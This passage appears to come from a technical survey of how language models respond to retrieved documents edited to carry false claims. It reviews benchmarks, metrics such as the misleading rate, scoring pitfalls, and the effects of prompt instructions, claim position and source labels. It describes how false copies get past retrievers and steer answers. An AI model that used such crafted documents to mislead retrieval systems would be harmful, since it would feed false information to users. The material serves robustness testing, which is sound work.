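Gemma and Llama agreed even less about the most basic requirement of a negated source, that the new claim be incompatible with the old. They gave the same verdict on 53 percent of the claims. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, adjusts the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The agreement score was 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Working backwards, we can estimate that chance alone would have produced about 50 or 51 percent agreement.

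The white-blood-cell example shows how this can happen. A count could often stay high for a week after an infection clears and then return to normal, in which case both sentences are true. Most readers would still say they conflict. One model may have checked whether both claims could be true, and the other whether an ordinary reader would see a contradiction. The human ratings of 90 and 78 percent suggest most of the claims conflict in the ordinary sense.

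Abrishamchian and colleagues regard the question as subjective, so they record the verdict as a label and do not filter on it. This is reasonable for testing search systems, their purpose, but would be a poor choice for measuring adoption, because a model that accepts a compatible claim has made no mistake. Questions with a single answer, such as a capital city or a date, mostly avoid the problem.

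### Search does not keep the false copy out

Abrishamchian and colleagues also used the benchmark to measure how often three retrievers scored an original document above its edited copy when both were in the same collection. Two were dense retrievers, which compare texts as lists of numbers, as the original RAG system did. The third was BM25, an older method that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

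The dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, ranked the original first in 56.0 and 52.2 percent of pairs, and BM25 did so in 68.8 percent. Chance would give 50 percent. For the smallest edits, which changed less than 2 percent of the document, BM25 reached 83.9 percent, while the dense retrievers stayed below 60 percent.

BM25 cannot detect which copy is true. It probably favours the original only because the rewritten sentence loses some of the query's words or makes the document slightly longer, which BM25 penalises. A false document written to match likely queries should be able to cancel that advantage. The dense retrievers barely distinguish between the two copies, so a false copy has a good chance of reaching the model whenever the original does. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) also pairs Wikipedia passages with minimally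 edited false copies, and reports that dense models do worse on queries that contain negation. Because false copies can reach the model through a search, tests that supply them directly are less artificial than they may seem.

### Comparing edits on the same questions: RAGSTRESS

Yang and colleagues, three researchers at Amazon, compared four types of corruption on one set of questions. They turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects into short reference articles. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each, one for every combination of type and severity (subtle, moderate or obvious). The types were:

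- **Factual corruption:** the article gives a wrong option as the answer.
- **Contradiction:** the article keeps the right answer and adds a statement that another option is correct.
- **Numeric typo:** a number in the answer changes, for example from 100 to 10.
- **Relevance poisoning:** the article gains two or three off-topic sentences.

Five models answered 700 of the questions, with five retrieved documents at a time and a neutral prompt that did not mention possible errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities.

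| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Relevance poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 |

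Yang and colleagues report that factual corruption and contradiction overturned 25 to 72 percent of the answers that were right with clean documents. Their table supports that range only for factual corruption, since contradictions overturned about 11 percent of such answers from Claude Opus 4.6. These percentages also have a different denominator from the misleading rate, because they include questions that a model could answer only by reading the document. For Llama 3.1 8B, such questions make up more than half of those it got right with clean documents.

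The design of the documents largely explains why some corruptions are harmful and others mild. Each article contains the phrase "the correct answer is", followed by the letter and text of an option, and only the letter is scored. Numeric typos and off-topic sentences leave the right letter in place, so a model that copies it scores full marks, while factual corruption changes the letter. The result shows that models tend to copy a stated answer, but it gives little evidence about how a typo would affect someone who needed the number.

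Some documents may also lack their intended typo, because many exam answers contain no number to change and the only filter that Yang and colleagues describe checks a document's format. Fasolino's experience with number edits suggests that testers should log which documents actually changed.

The severity labels are even weaker. They reflect only what Claude 3 Haiku was prompted to write, and nobody checked whether human readers would find the "obvious" errors more obvious. Severity made almost no difference for factual corruption, but among contradictions, the moderate ones did the most damage to four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 55.7 percent with subtle contradictions, 41.1 percent with moderate ones and 56.1 percent with obvious ones. Confident but measured contradictions may be the most persuasive, or Haiku may have written better ones at that setting, as Yang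 and colleagues concede.

The articles are rewritten test questions, so each one matches its question perfectly, which real sources seldom do. This probably exaggerates both the harm from false documents and the benefit of clean ones. Yang and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a way to compare systems, not as a forecast of failure rates.

Without documents, Qwen3-32B beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points, but with factually corrupted documents it trailed by about 45. Both models read the same articles, so the template and the severity labels can't easily explain the gap. Opus may find it easier to detect falsehoods written by Haiku, a model from the same family, which might explain part of the gap. But Claude Sonnet 4 also belongs to that family, and it lost 47 points.

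## Establishing what the model knew and scoring what it did

Scores that cover every question, like those of Yang and colleagues, mix answers that the false documents changed with answers that were wrong even without them. To separate the two, a tester needs the model's closed-book answer to each question.

### What a wrong answer does not show

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. Of these, 59.6 percent repeated the planted name, 4.3 percent were correct and 36.2 percent were wrong in some other way. The false passages may not have caused those other errors, because even with the correct passages, the models matched the reference answer on only 53 to 73 percent of the same questions.

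How many of the answers a model already knows also depends on the question set. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports closed-book results for four models on several benchmarks, with accuracy of 39 to 61 percent on ConflictBank and 73 to 93 percent on CounterFact. A raw error rate would therefore be higher on ConflictBank than on CounterFact even if false documents had the same effect on both.

The misleading rate avoids this problem by leaving out questions that the model got wrong beforehand. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) applies the same filter, on the grounds that any later errors must come from the retrieved context. That is mostly right, but a model can also switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when given true documents.

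*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) pairs real web pages that give opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Llama 3.1 8B answered 77.9 percent of the questions correctly with no page, 37.8 percent after reading the incorrect page, and 70 percent after reading the correct one. The 7.9-point drop with correct pages may be partly due to length, since the pages average 2,347 words and may have distracted the model. The instructions also changed, from using parametric knowledge when there was no page to answering from the context when there was one. Some of the 40-point drop with incorrect pages may have the same causes.

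*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar effect with text that was relevant and true but did not contain the whole answer. The researchers read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly without the text but failed with it. In 93.5 percent of them, the model relied only on the text, although it was instructed to use its own knowledge too.

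A tester can check for this by running each question a third time, with the unedited document. Zhou and colleagues did this for two models, which gave the foil at most 0.3 percent of the time with the unedited document. With a control like that, a tester can be fairly confident that the edit caused the models to give the foil when they read the edited document.

### The measures and a worked example

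Suppose a test has N questions. The model answers K of them correctly closed-book and gets the other U wrong. After it reads the edited documents, each of the K answers falls into one of four groups:

- F: it switches to the foil
- R: it still gives the right answer
- H: it hedges, meaning that it declines or reports a conflict without settling on an answer
- O: it gives some other wrong answer

An answer that reports the conflict and then settles on the true answer belongs in R. The table applies the usual measures to a 100-question test. The model gets 70 questions right closed-book. After it is given the edited documents, it switches to the foil on 14 of those 70, stays right on 50 and hedges on 6.

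| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (right closed-book − right with edited documents) / N | (70 − 50) / 100 = 20 points |
| Misleading rate | F / K | 14 / 70 = 20% |
| Retention of the correct answer | R / K | 50 / 70 = 71% |
| Hedging rate | H / K | 6 / 70 = 9% |
| Beneficial correction rate | (questions in U that true documents put right) / U | 24 / 30 = 80% |

For the first row, we assume that the 30 questions the model got wrong closed-book are still answered wrong with the edited documents. The last row needs a separate run with true documents, and we also assume the 24 corrections. The beneficial correction rate and the misleading rate both follow Zhou and colleagues.

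The accuracy drop of 20 points and the misleading rate of 20 percent match only by coincidence. The drop counts 20 lost answers out of 100, including the 6 hedges, while the misleading rate counts 14 foils out of 70. If all 20 lost answers had switched to the foil, the misleading rate would be 29 percent, and if all 20 had been hedges, it would be zero. The accuracy drop would still be 20 points and plain accuracy 50 percent in both cases, although a user would much rather have a model that hedges than one that repeats falsehoods.

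A raw count of foils errs in the other direction. A model without an answer has little basis for rejecting a document, so it might also give the foil on, say, 25 of the 30 questions it never knew. That makes 39 foils in 100 answers, nearly twice the misleading rate, but 25 of them did not replace a correct answer.

The beneficial correction rate is included because a model can score perfectly on false documents by ignoring all documents. Its misleading rate and correction rate would both be zero, and giving it a search tool would be pointless.

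These rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B failed to correct 66.5 percent of its wrong answers when it read a correct page, and abandoned 58.7 percent of its right answers when it read an incorrect one. They conclude that models are more likely to fail by over-relying on their own knowledge than by believing misleading text. But the model had only 22.1 percent of its answers wrong to begin with. As shares of all the answers, the two failures come to

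0.665 × 22.1 ≈ 15 percent

0.587 × 77.9 ≈ 46 percent

An incorrect page therefore produced about three times as many failures as a correct page did. (The paper also puts switches from right to wrong at 40.3 percent of all instances, which would be only 52 percent of the right answers. The two figures probably have different denominators, or one of them is wrong.)

### Ranking models that know different things

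The misleading rate is hard to compare between models because each model has its own set of K questions. For example, model A's K questions might cover 40 famous facts and 30 obscure ones, while model B's cover only the 40 famous ones.

| | Famous facts misled | Obscure facts misled | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Model B | 6 of 40 (15%) | none known | 6 of 40 (15%) |

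Model B has the lower overall rate of accepting false evidence, but model A accepts it less often on questions that both models answer correctly without it. Model A's overall rate is higher only because it also answers obscure questions correctly, and false evidence changes those answers more easily.

Models that know different facts can be compared on the questions they all answered correctly closed-book. Zhou and colleagues tried this with 500 questions, of which one model knew 338, another knew 259, and both knew 232. The shared set tends to shrink as models are added and probably leans towards well-known facts, so results on it are worth reporting alongside each model's closed-book accuracy and its rate on all the questions it knew.

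### ClashEval: confidence and the size of the error

The example assumes that models give up obscure facts more easily than famous ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the related idea that models are less likely to accept a false document when they are confident in their own answer.

They collected nearly 1,300 questions on drug dosages, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. Then they changed the answer in each document. They multiplied dosages, records and figures from the news by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places at three levels, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical).

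The first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the false answer | Neither | Accepted a true correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
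| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

According to the abstract, models override correct knowledge more than 60 percent of the time, but only two of the six models did. Claude Opus overrode correct knowledge about half as often as GPT-4o and accepted true corrections equally often, so its resistance did not come from ignoring documents. Measuring only how often a model takes the false answer is not enough. Llama 3 took it less often than GPT-4o, but it also kept the right answer less often, because a quarter of its answers were neither.

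Another table in the paper lists a "context bias" for each model that is half the figure given here, such as 30.4 percent for GPT-4o. It would be half as large if the denominator also included an equal number of cases where the document was right. Quoting 30.4 percent as GPT-4o's misleading rate therefore understates the rate by half.

The denominators also vary a lot between subjects. GPT-4o knew 63 percent of the sports records but only 9 percent of the news answers, so its news results come from about 21 questions.

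Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the words of its closed-book answer. They sorted answers into ten bands by this probability and fitted a line to the share of answers in each band for which the model followed the document instead. The slopes ran from about −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject and the model. At the steepest slope, a model was 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document for every 10 points of added probability. Even going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points, so confidence leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

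Models also followed documents less often when the false value was further from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg (the reference answer was 30). It switched to 45 mg when a document gave that value, but still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

Some apparent rejections may have nothing to do with what the model already knew. When asked closed-book where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Kharkiv". When given a document that placed the birth in "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered "Simferopol". Since it had not given that answer before, it probably worked out the real name from the joke or from other details in the passage. Without the closed-book answer, the model would look as if it had trusted its memory over an absurd document.

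### The same question with newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. When a prompt put one false sentence before the question, four of the models followed it almost as often for famous subjects as for obscure ones. GPT-5.5, for example, followed it 99 percent of the time for both. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, following it 95 percent of the time for obscure subjects and 72 percent for famous ones.

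The results changed when the model's closed-book answer appeared earlier in the same conversation. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer on 95 percent of obscure subjects but only 71 percent of famous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly identical figures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 95 percent or more for both groups.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the model having committed to an answer, but the second message in these conversations also opened with the words "New source disagrees", which the single-sentence prompt did not contain. Either the earlier answer or the warning could have made the models more careful. Most of the rates also cover all the questions, though the models got only 40 to 62 percent of them right closed-book. Part of the difference between famous and obscure subjects may therefore come from whether the models knew the fact.

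Testers should ask the closed-book question in a separate conversation. Otherwise the model's baseline answer becomes part of the context and alters the result it is supposed to help interpret.

### Whether a correct answer is stable

A correct closed-book answer may also be a lucky guess, or a fact the model can recite without knowing much about it. Asking the same question many times helps rule out guesses. In *Illusions of Confidence*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they then showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent.

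In one case the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but abandoned that answer when other agents all named Jacob Palis. This shows that a model can abandon an answer it has given consistently, though it is not direct evidence about negated sources because the model saw other agents' opinions rather than documents.

Xu and colleagues propose checking related facts as well. For each target question they wrote about eight neighbour questions, on matters such as the person's profession or what must be true if the answer is right. The score, which they call Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is

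S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the m neighbours. The second factor is a geometric mean. If a model always gets the target right and gets four neighbours right 100, 90, 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is

1 × (1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.75

One neighbour that the model always gets wrong brings the whole score to zero.

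The researchers then took questions that four models had answered with perfect consistency and compared the top and bottom 35 percent by this score. In the most relevant test, they gave the models passages attributed to sources such as blogs or academic papers. Some passages made false claims, and others contained only true statements about the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 15 percent for high-scoring facts and 19 to 24 percent for low-scoring ones. The drop was larger for low-scoring facts in all four models.

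The score therefore captures something that repeating the question misses, but this may largely be how familiar the fact is. A model that rated the questions gave high-scoring facts a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, against about 4 for low-scoring ones, and also rated them easier. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the set-up. In the main experiment, when all its peers gave wrong answers, the same Qwen3 model was 62 percent accurate on low-scoring facts and 81 percent on high-scoring ones, far above the 33.8 percent in the pilot.

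A model can abandon an answer that it is still able to produce. When the researchers asked the Qwen3 model to reconsider after a misleading conversation, the fall in its accuracy on low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8 to 16 percent, so it recovered some of the answers it had given up.

Two scoring choices somewhat inflate these accuracy figures. Xu and colleagues excluded refusals, so a model that refused nine questions and answered a tenth correctly would score 100 percent. They also accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so "York" would count as correct when the reference was "New York".

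### Deciding what an answer counts as

Most tests with short answers use a program that looks for the foil and the true answer in the model's response. Exact match requires the whole response to equal one of them, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A looser rule searches for either answer anywhere in the text. Both work well when the response is just "Toronto", but they can misscore responses that report a conflict.

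| Response | Exact match | Foil present, true answer absent | What a reader would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toronto." | Foil | Misled | False claim adopted |
| "The passage names Toronto, but the capital is Ottawa." | Neither | Not misled | True answer kept, conflict reported |
| "The passage names Toronto, which is a mistake." | Neither | Misled | False claim rejected, no answer given |
| "Toronto, although other sources give Ottawa." | Neither | Not misled | False claim adopted, conflict reported |

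The looser rule gets the last two rows backwards, since it counts a rejection as adoption and misses an adoption.

Zhou and colleagues checked their program against human readers on 450 responses. The readers labelled 78 as hedges. The program had counted three of these as correct, four as foils and the rest as neither. This error rate is low, but the prompts asked for a single short answer without explanation. A test that lets the model explain its answer should produce many more responses like those in the table.

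Even when hedges are identified correctly, the way they are scored can change the headline rate. In the worked example, 14 foils out of 70 give a rate of 20 percent. Leaving out the 6 hedges raises it to 22 percent, and counting them as adoption raises it to 29 percent. The range is much wider for DeepSeek V3 in the experiment by Jeripity Venkata. After committing to an answer, the model followed the false sentence in 53.4 percent of cases and gave neither answer in 25.5 percent. Its rate is 53 percent if the "neither" responses count as non-adoption, 72 percent if they are left out, and 79 percent if they count as adoption.

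Multiple choice avoids most of these problems by preventing the model from saying anything else. Zhang and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so their models could not hedge at all. The cost is that guesses enter the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B got 42.3 percent of Yang and colleagues' four-option questions right closed-book. If it either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the options, the share k that it knew satisfies

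k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.423

which gives k ≈ 0.23. On that assumption, nearly half of its right answers were lucky guesses, and switching away from them would not show that false documents had overridden knowledge. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would remove most of them.

Longer answers, such as the medical conclusions in MedMeta, have no single name to search for, and BERTScore barely registered the reversed findings there, so scoring them requires human readers or a model acting as judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when the reference answer was replaced with a different one, model judges often ignored the new reference if it contradicted their own knowledge, but graded almost normally if it agreed. If a tester supplies "Toronto" as the reference to count adoptions, the judge may therefore mark "Toronto" wrong, which makes the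 tested model look more resistant than it is.

Testers are probably safer giving the judge both answers, without marking either as true, than asking it what is correct. They can then ask which answer, if any, the response settles on and, separately, whether the response reports a conflict. Human readers should check a sample that includes hedges and reported conflicts, since a judge is most likely to misclassify those.

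## Telling the model how far to trust its documents

How often a model adopts a false claim depends partly on how the prompt presents the documents. The prompt may include an instruction to trust either the documents or the model's own knowledge when they disagree. It may also include a document's source or a warning that a particular claim is false.

### Strict and soft instructions

Zhou and colleagues built RAG-Stress largely to measure how much a rule for such conflicts matters. They drew questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SearchQA (quiz clues with search results) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). For each question, they took a passage that supported the right answer and edited the one statement containing that answer, so that the passage supported a wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. They kept the content of the rest of the passage.

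The model received the passage with one of two instructions. The strict one made the documents the "primary source of truth" and called for an answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one let the model use the documents but told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". Since both allowed only a short answer, the model had little room to report a conflict.

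The fifteen systems included seven large models that companies sell access to, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four others were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents, models trained by reinforcement learning to look up answers. Zhou and colleagues switched off live search and gave every system fixed documents.

The misleading rate was higher under the strict instruction for every system on every question set. The average gap across systems was 10.9 percentage points on SearchQA, about 12 on TriviaQA and 13.5 on HotpotQA. The table shows the average misleading rates on TriviaQA, in percent, by the false answer's position in the passage.

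| Systems | Soft, beginning | Soft, middle | Soft, end | Strict, beginning | Strict, middle | Strict, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | 8.6 | 8.0 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| Small open models | 22.9 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 42.5 |
| Search agents | 36.9 | 35.7 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 52.2 |

The gap between the two instructions is about the same size in each group, but the strict instruction more than doubled the rate of foil answers for the commercial models and raised it by little more than a quarter for the search agents. The search agents gave the foil in over a third of cases even when the prompt invited them to overrule the document. They may have learned in training to rely on whatever a search returns, though they also differ from the other systems in other ways. A model that always copied its documents would have no gap, so a small gap is not evidence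 of robustness.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect is unsurprising, since the strict instruction asks for this behaviour. The commercial models' low compliance is more surprising. They gave the foil on only 20 to 25 percent of the questions they knew, whereas GPT-5.5 followed a single false sentence 99 percent of the time in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the details around an edited statement still fitted the true answer, as in the clumsy name swaps that ChatGPT resisted. Failed edits probably explain little of the difference. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edits and found that 88.1 percent supported the foil, kept the relation the question asked about, read fluently and did not leak the true answer. Counting only those edits widened the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

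The effect persisted with two other wordings of each instruction, with a gap of 7.8 to 11.6 points in tests on 300 questions and two models. It also appeared for all fifteen systems on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. On the English questions, the commercial models averaged 11.1 percent under the soft instruction and 24.0 percent under the strict one.

RAG-Stress has no neutral condition, with a prompt that supplies the documents without any instruction about conflicts, so we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from the strict instruction and how much is protection from the soft one. Many real prompts are probably closer to neutral than to either. To predict how a particular product behaves, testers should use that product's own prompt.

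### Whether strictness brings more corrections

An instruction to defer to documents might be worth using despite its drawbacks if it also led models to accept more true corrections. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions, using compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model answered every question without documents, then with true documents and with edited ones under both instructions.

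| | Soft | Strict | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: right answers replaced by the foil | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama: wrong answers put right by true documents | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen: right answers replaced by the foil | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen: wrong answers put right by true documents | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 (−1.5 to 1.8) |

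The strict instruction clearly increased harmful switches, and the audit found no matching gain in useful corrections. The upper bounds of the intervals for that gain are 1 point for Llama and 1.8 points for Qwen.

That result may not hold for every kind of question. Trivia answers seldom change, so a model that gets one wrong probably doesn't know the answer, and the soft instruction gives it no reason to resist the document. But if a model confidently remembers last year's office-holder, the soft instruction could lead it to reject a true update as conflicting with a well-known fact. The audit did not include a set of such questions.

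The main experiment shows a similar pattern for accuracy with true documents. On the three general question sets, the strict instruction changed each group's average accuracy by less than 2 points. The effect was larger for some groups on the Chinese medical questions, where the instruction raised accuracy by 1.4 points for the commercial models, 3.2 for the small open ones and 5.4 for the search agents, but Zhou and colleagues give no intervals for these figures.

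The audit also shows that misleading rates don't carry over well from one test to another. On TriviaQA questions with the soft instruction, Llama 3 8B's rate was 23 to 31 percent in the main experiment and 50.5 percent in the audit. Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 19–26 percent to 54.2 percent. The audit used compressed models, shortened passages and a different selection of questions, any of which could explain the increase. It still found a gap between the strict and soft instructions.

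### Where the false claim sits in a passage

Zhou and colleagues rearranged each passage to put the statement containing the answer near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. On average across all fifteen models, a false claim was most misleading near the end and least misleading in the middle. On TriviaQA under the strict instruction, the average rates at which models were misled were 37.0 percent for the end, 31.4 for the beginning and 30.3 for the middle. The averages followed the same order on the other two datasets and under the soft instruction, but some individual models did not.

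Only part of this ordering is well established. In a follow-up with 300 questions and two models, moving the false claim from the middle to the end raised the strict misleading rate by 10.9 points for one model and 9.6 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The difference between the beginning and the middle was within the noise, as were all differences under the soft instruction.

The end effect is nearly as large as the instruction's effect, so it can distort comparisons between tests. Encyclopedia articles often state the main fact in their opening sentence, so a test that edits them might find lower rates than one whose generated passages end with the false claim, even if the models were equally susceptible.

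### Naming the source

Most negated-source tests present false documents without saying where they came from, but documents given to a deployed system often carry a web address or a publisher's name. *Whose Facts Win?* measured the effect of such labels with pairs of tables that gave conflicting information about a fictional entity. All 13 open models tested favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred tables from government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

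Testers should therefore expect models to accept a false document more often when it carries a government label than when the same text carries a stranger's name.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, stated the source's reliability as a number. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Each model answered once without a hint, and again after a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X." For a given question, X was always the same wrong option. Their measure is essentially the misleading rate, except that it excludes unusable responses from the denominator.

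| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Misled, 20% source | Misled, 50% source | Misled, 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's rate rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent as the stated reliability rose from 20 to 90 percent. Claude's rate rose much less, and the rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen barely changed.

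By the usual scoring, Gemma did worst with the 90 percent source and GPT-5.4 did best. But the models had no way of knowing that the source was wrong every time, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time deserves some deference from a model that is right about half the time. Suppose a model with accuracy a disagrees with a source with accuracy r, that their errors are independent, and that each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The odds that the source is right and the model wrong are then

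(1 − a) · r / (a · (1 − r))

For Gemma, where a is 0.594, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the 90 percent source and about 6 to 1 against the 20 percent source. Gemma's behaviour fits this calculation best of the models in the table. For GPT-5.4, the odds favour the 90 percent source by more than 10 to 1, yet the model switched less than a tenth of the time. Qwen's behaviour is hard to justify, because it followed the source that is usually wrong as often as the one that is usually right.

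The calculation is rough because a model can be much surer of some answers than others, and it should keep any answer it is more than 90 percent sure of. Ravikiran and Vohra say only that the results show a response to the stated number, and that judging whether a model defers too much would require knowing its confidence and the source's real competence. In a test, a label vouching for a false document changes what counts as a good answer. If the label is credible and the model has only a weak reason to disagree, adopting the false claim may be reasonable.

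The same experiment included labels without numbers. When the sentence attributed option X to a subject expert, the models changed their answers on 41.1 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly. When it attributed the option to most people who saw the question, they changed 12.5 percent. Neither sentence gave a reason for the choice. Documents usually offer reasons or details, so these figures measure the effect of a label alone and do not estimate how often models would adopt an answer from a labelled document.

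Ravikiran and Vohra also ran a condition with an irrelevant filler sentence, but they do not report how often a model switched to option X after reading it. Some of the smaller rates may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than deference.

### Recognising the better source and acting on it

A model may fail to use information about its sources because it has not understood which source is better. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested understanding and use separately. In their 500 invented scenarios, two sources give conflicting reports. One source has been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report to accept. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

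A model that relied entirely on the records would always change its choice with the swap, an effect of 100 points, while one that ignored them would show an effect of zero. In the main set of 300 scenarios, GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and had an effect of 100 points. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5 percent of the time but had an effect of zero. GPT-5.4 also identified the better source every time, but its effect was only 6.3 points, consistent with its weak response to stated reliability in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit. It did respond to other evidence, as its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from independent observations.

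A prompt that only mentions a document's poor record may therefore do nothing, even if the model can repeat the information perfectly. The researchers tested whether changing the prompt would help in three Qwen models. Restating the relevant facts before the decision raised the effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Putting those facts into a structured record added little. Adding a rule for how to weigh the evidence raised the effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points, respectively, to about 65 in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect did not exceed 0.6 points with any of the prompts.

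None of these scenarios had a correct answer at the point of conflict, so a larger effect does not mean a more accurate model. But the result helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found a consistent gap. Their two instructions are rules about which source to follow, and in at least two models such a rule changed behaviour more than information about the sources did.

### The SMeL Test

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models discount documents from obviously poor sources. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of seven sources, and each document carried a matching web address or label. The reliable sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The others were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and an unknown author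 of rambling texts.

Because the subjects were invented, no model had parametric knowledge of them. The test therefore isolates judgement about sources, which most negated-source tests mix with knowledge of the facts. It has three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source:** the model gets a factual question that only one unreliable document answers, and should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction:** a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
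- **Filtering a summary:** the model summarises a topic from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out the fact that appears only in the unreliable one.

Each context also contained irrelevant web pages as filler. The table shows failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and, in the last two tasks, the reliable one was from Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction with Britannica | Summary of both |
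|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The contrast between the first two tasks is more informative. The model o3 nearly always took its answer from fan fiction when it had no other document, but almost always used Britannica when the two disagreed. It could evidently tell the sources apart, but it seems to have used that ability to choose between documents and not to reject an inadequate one.

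This matters when all the evidence in a test is false, as in MedMeta, because a model that is good at comparing sources then has no true source to compare the false ones with.

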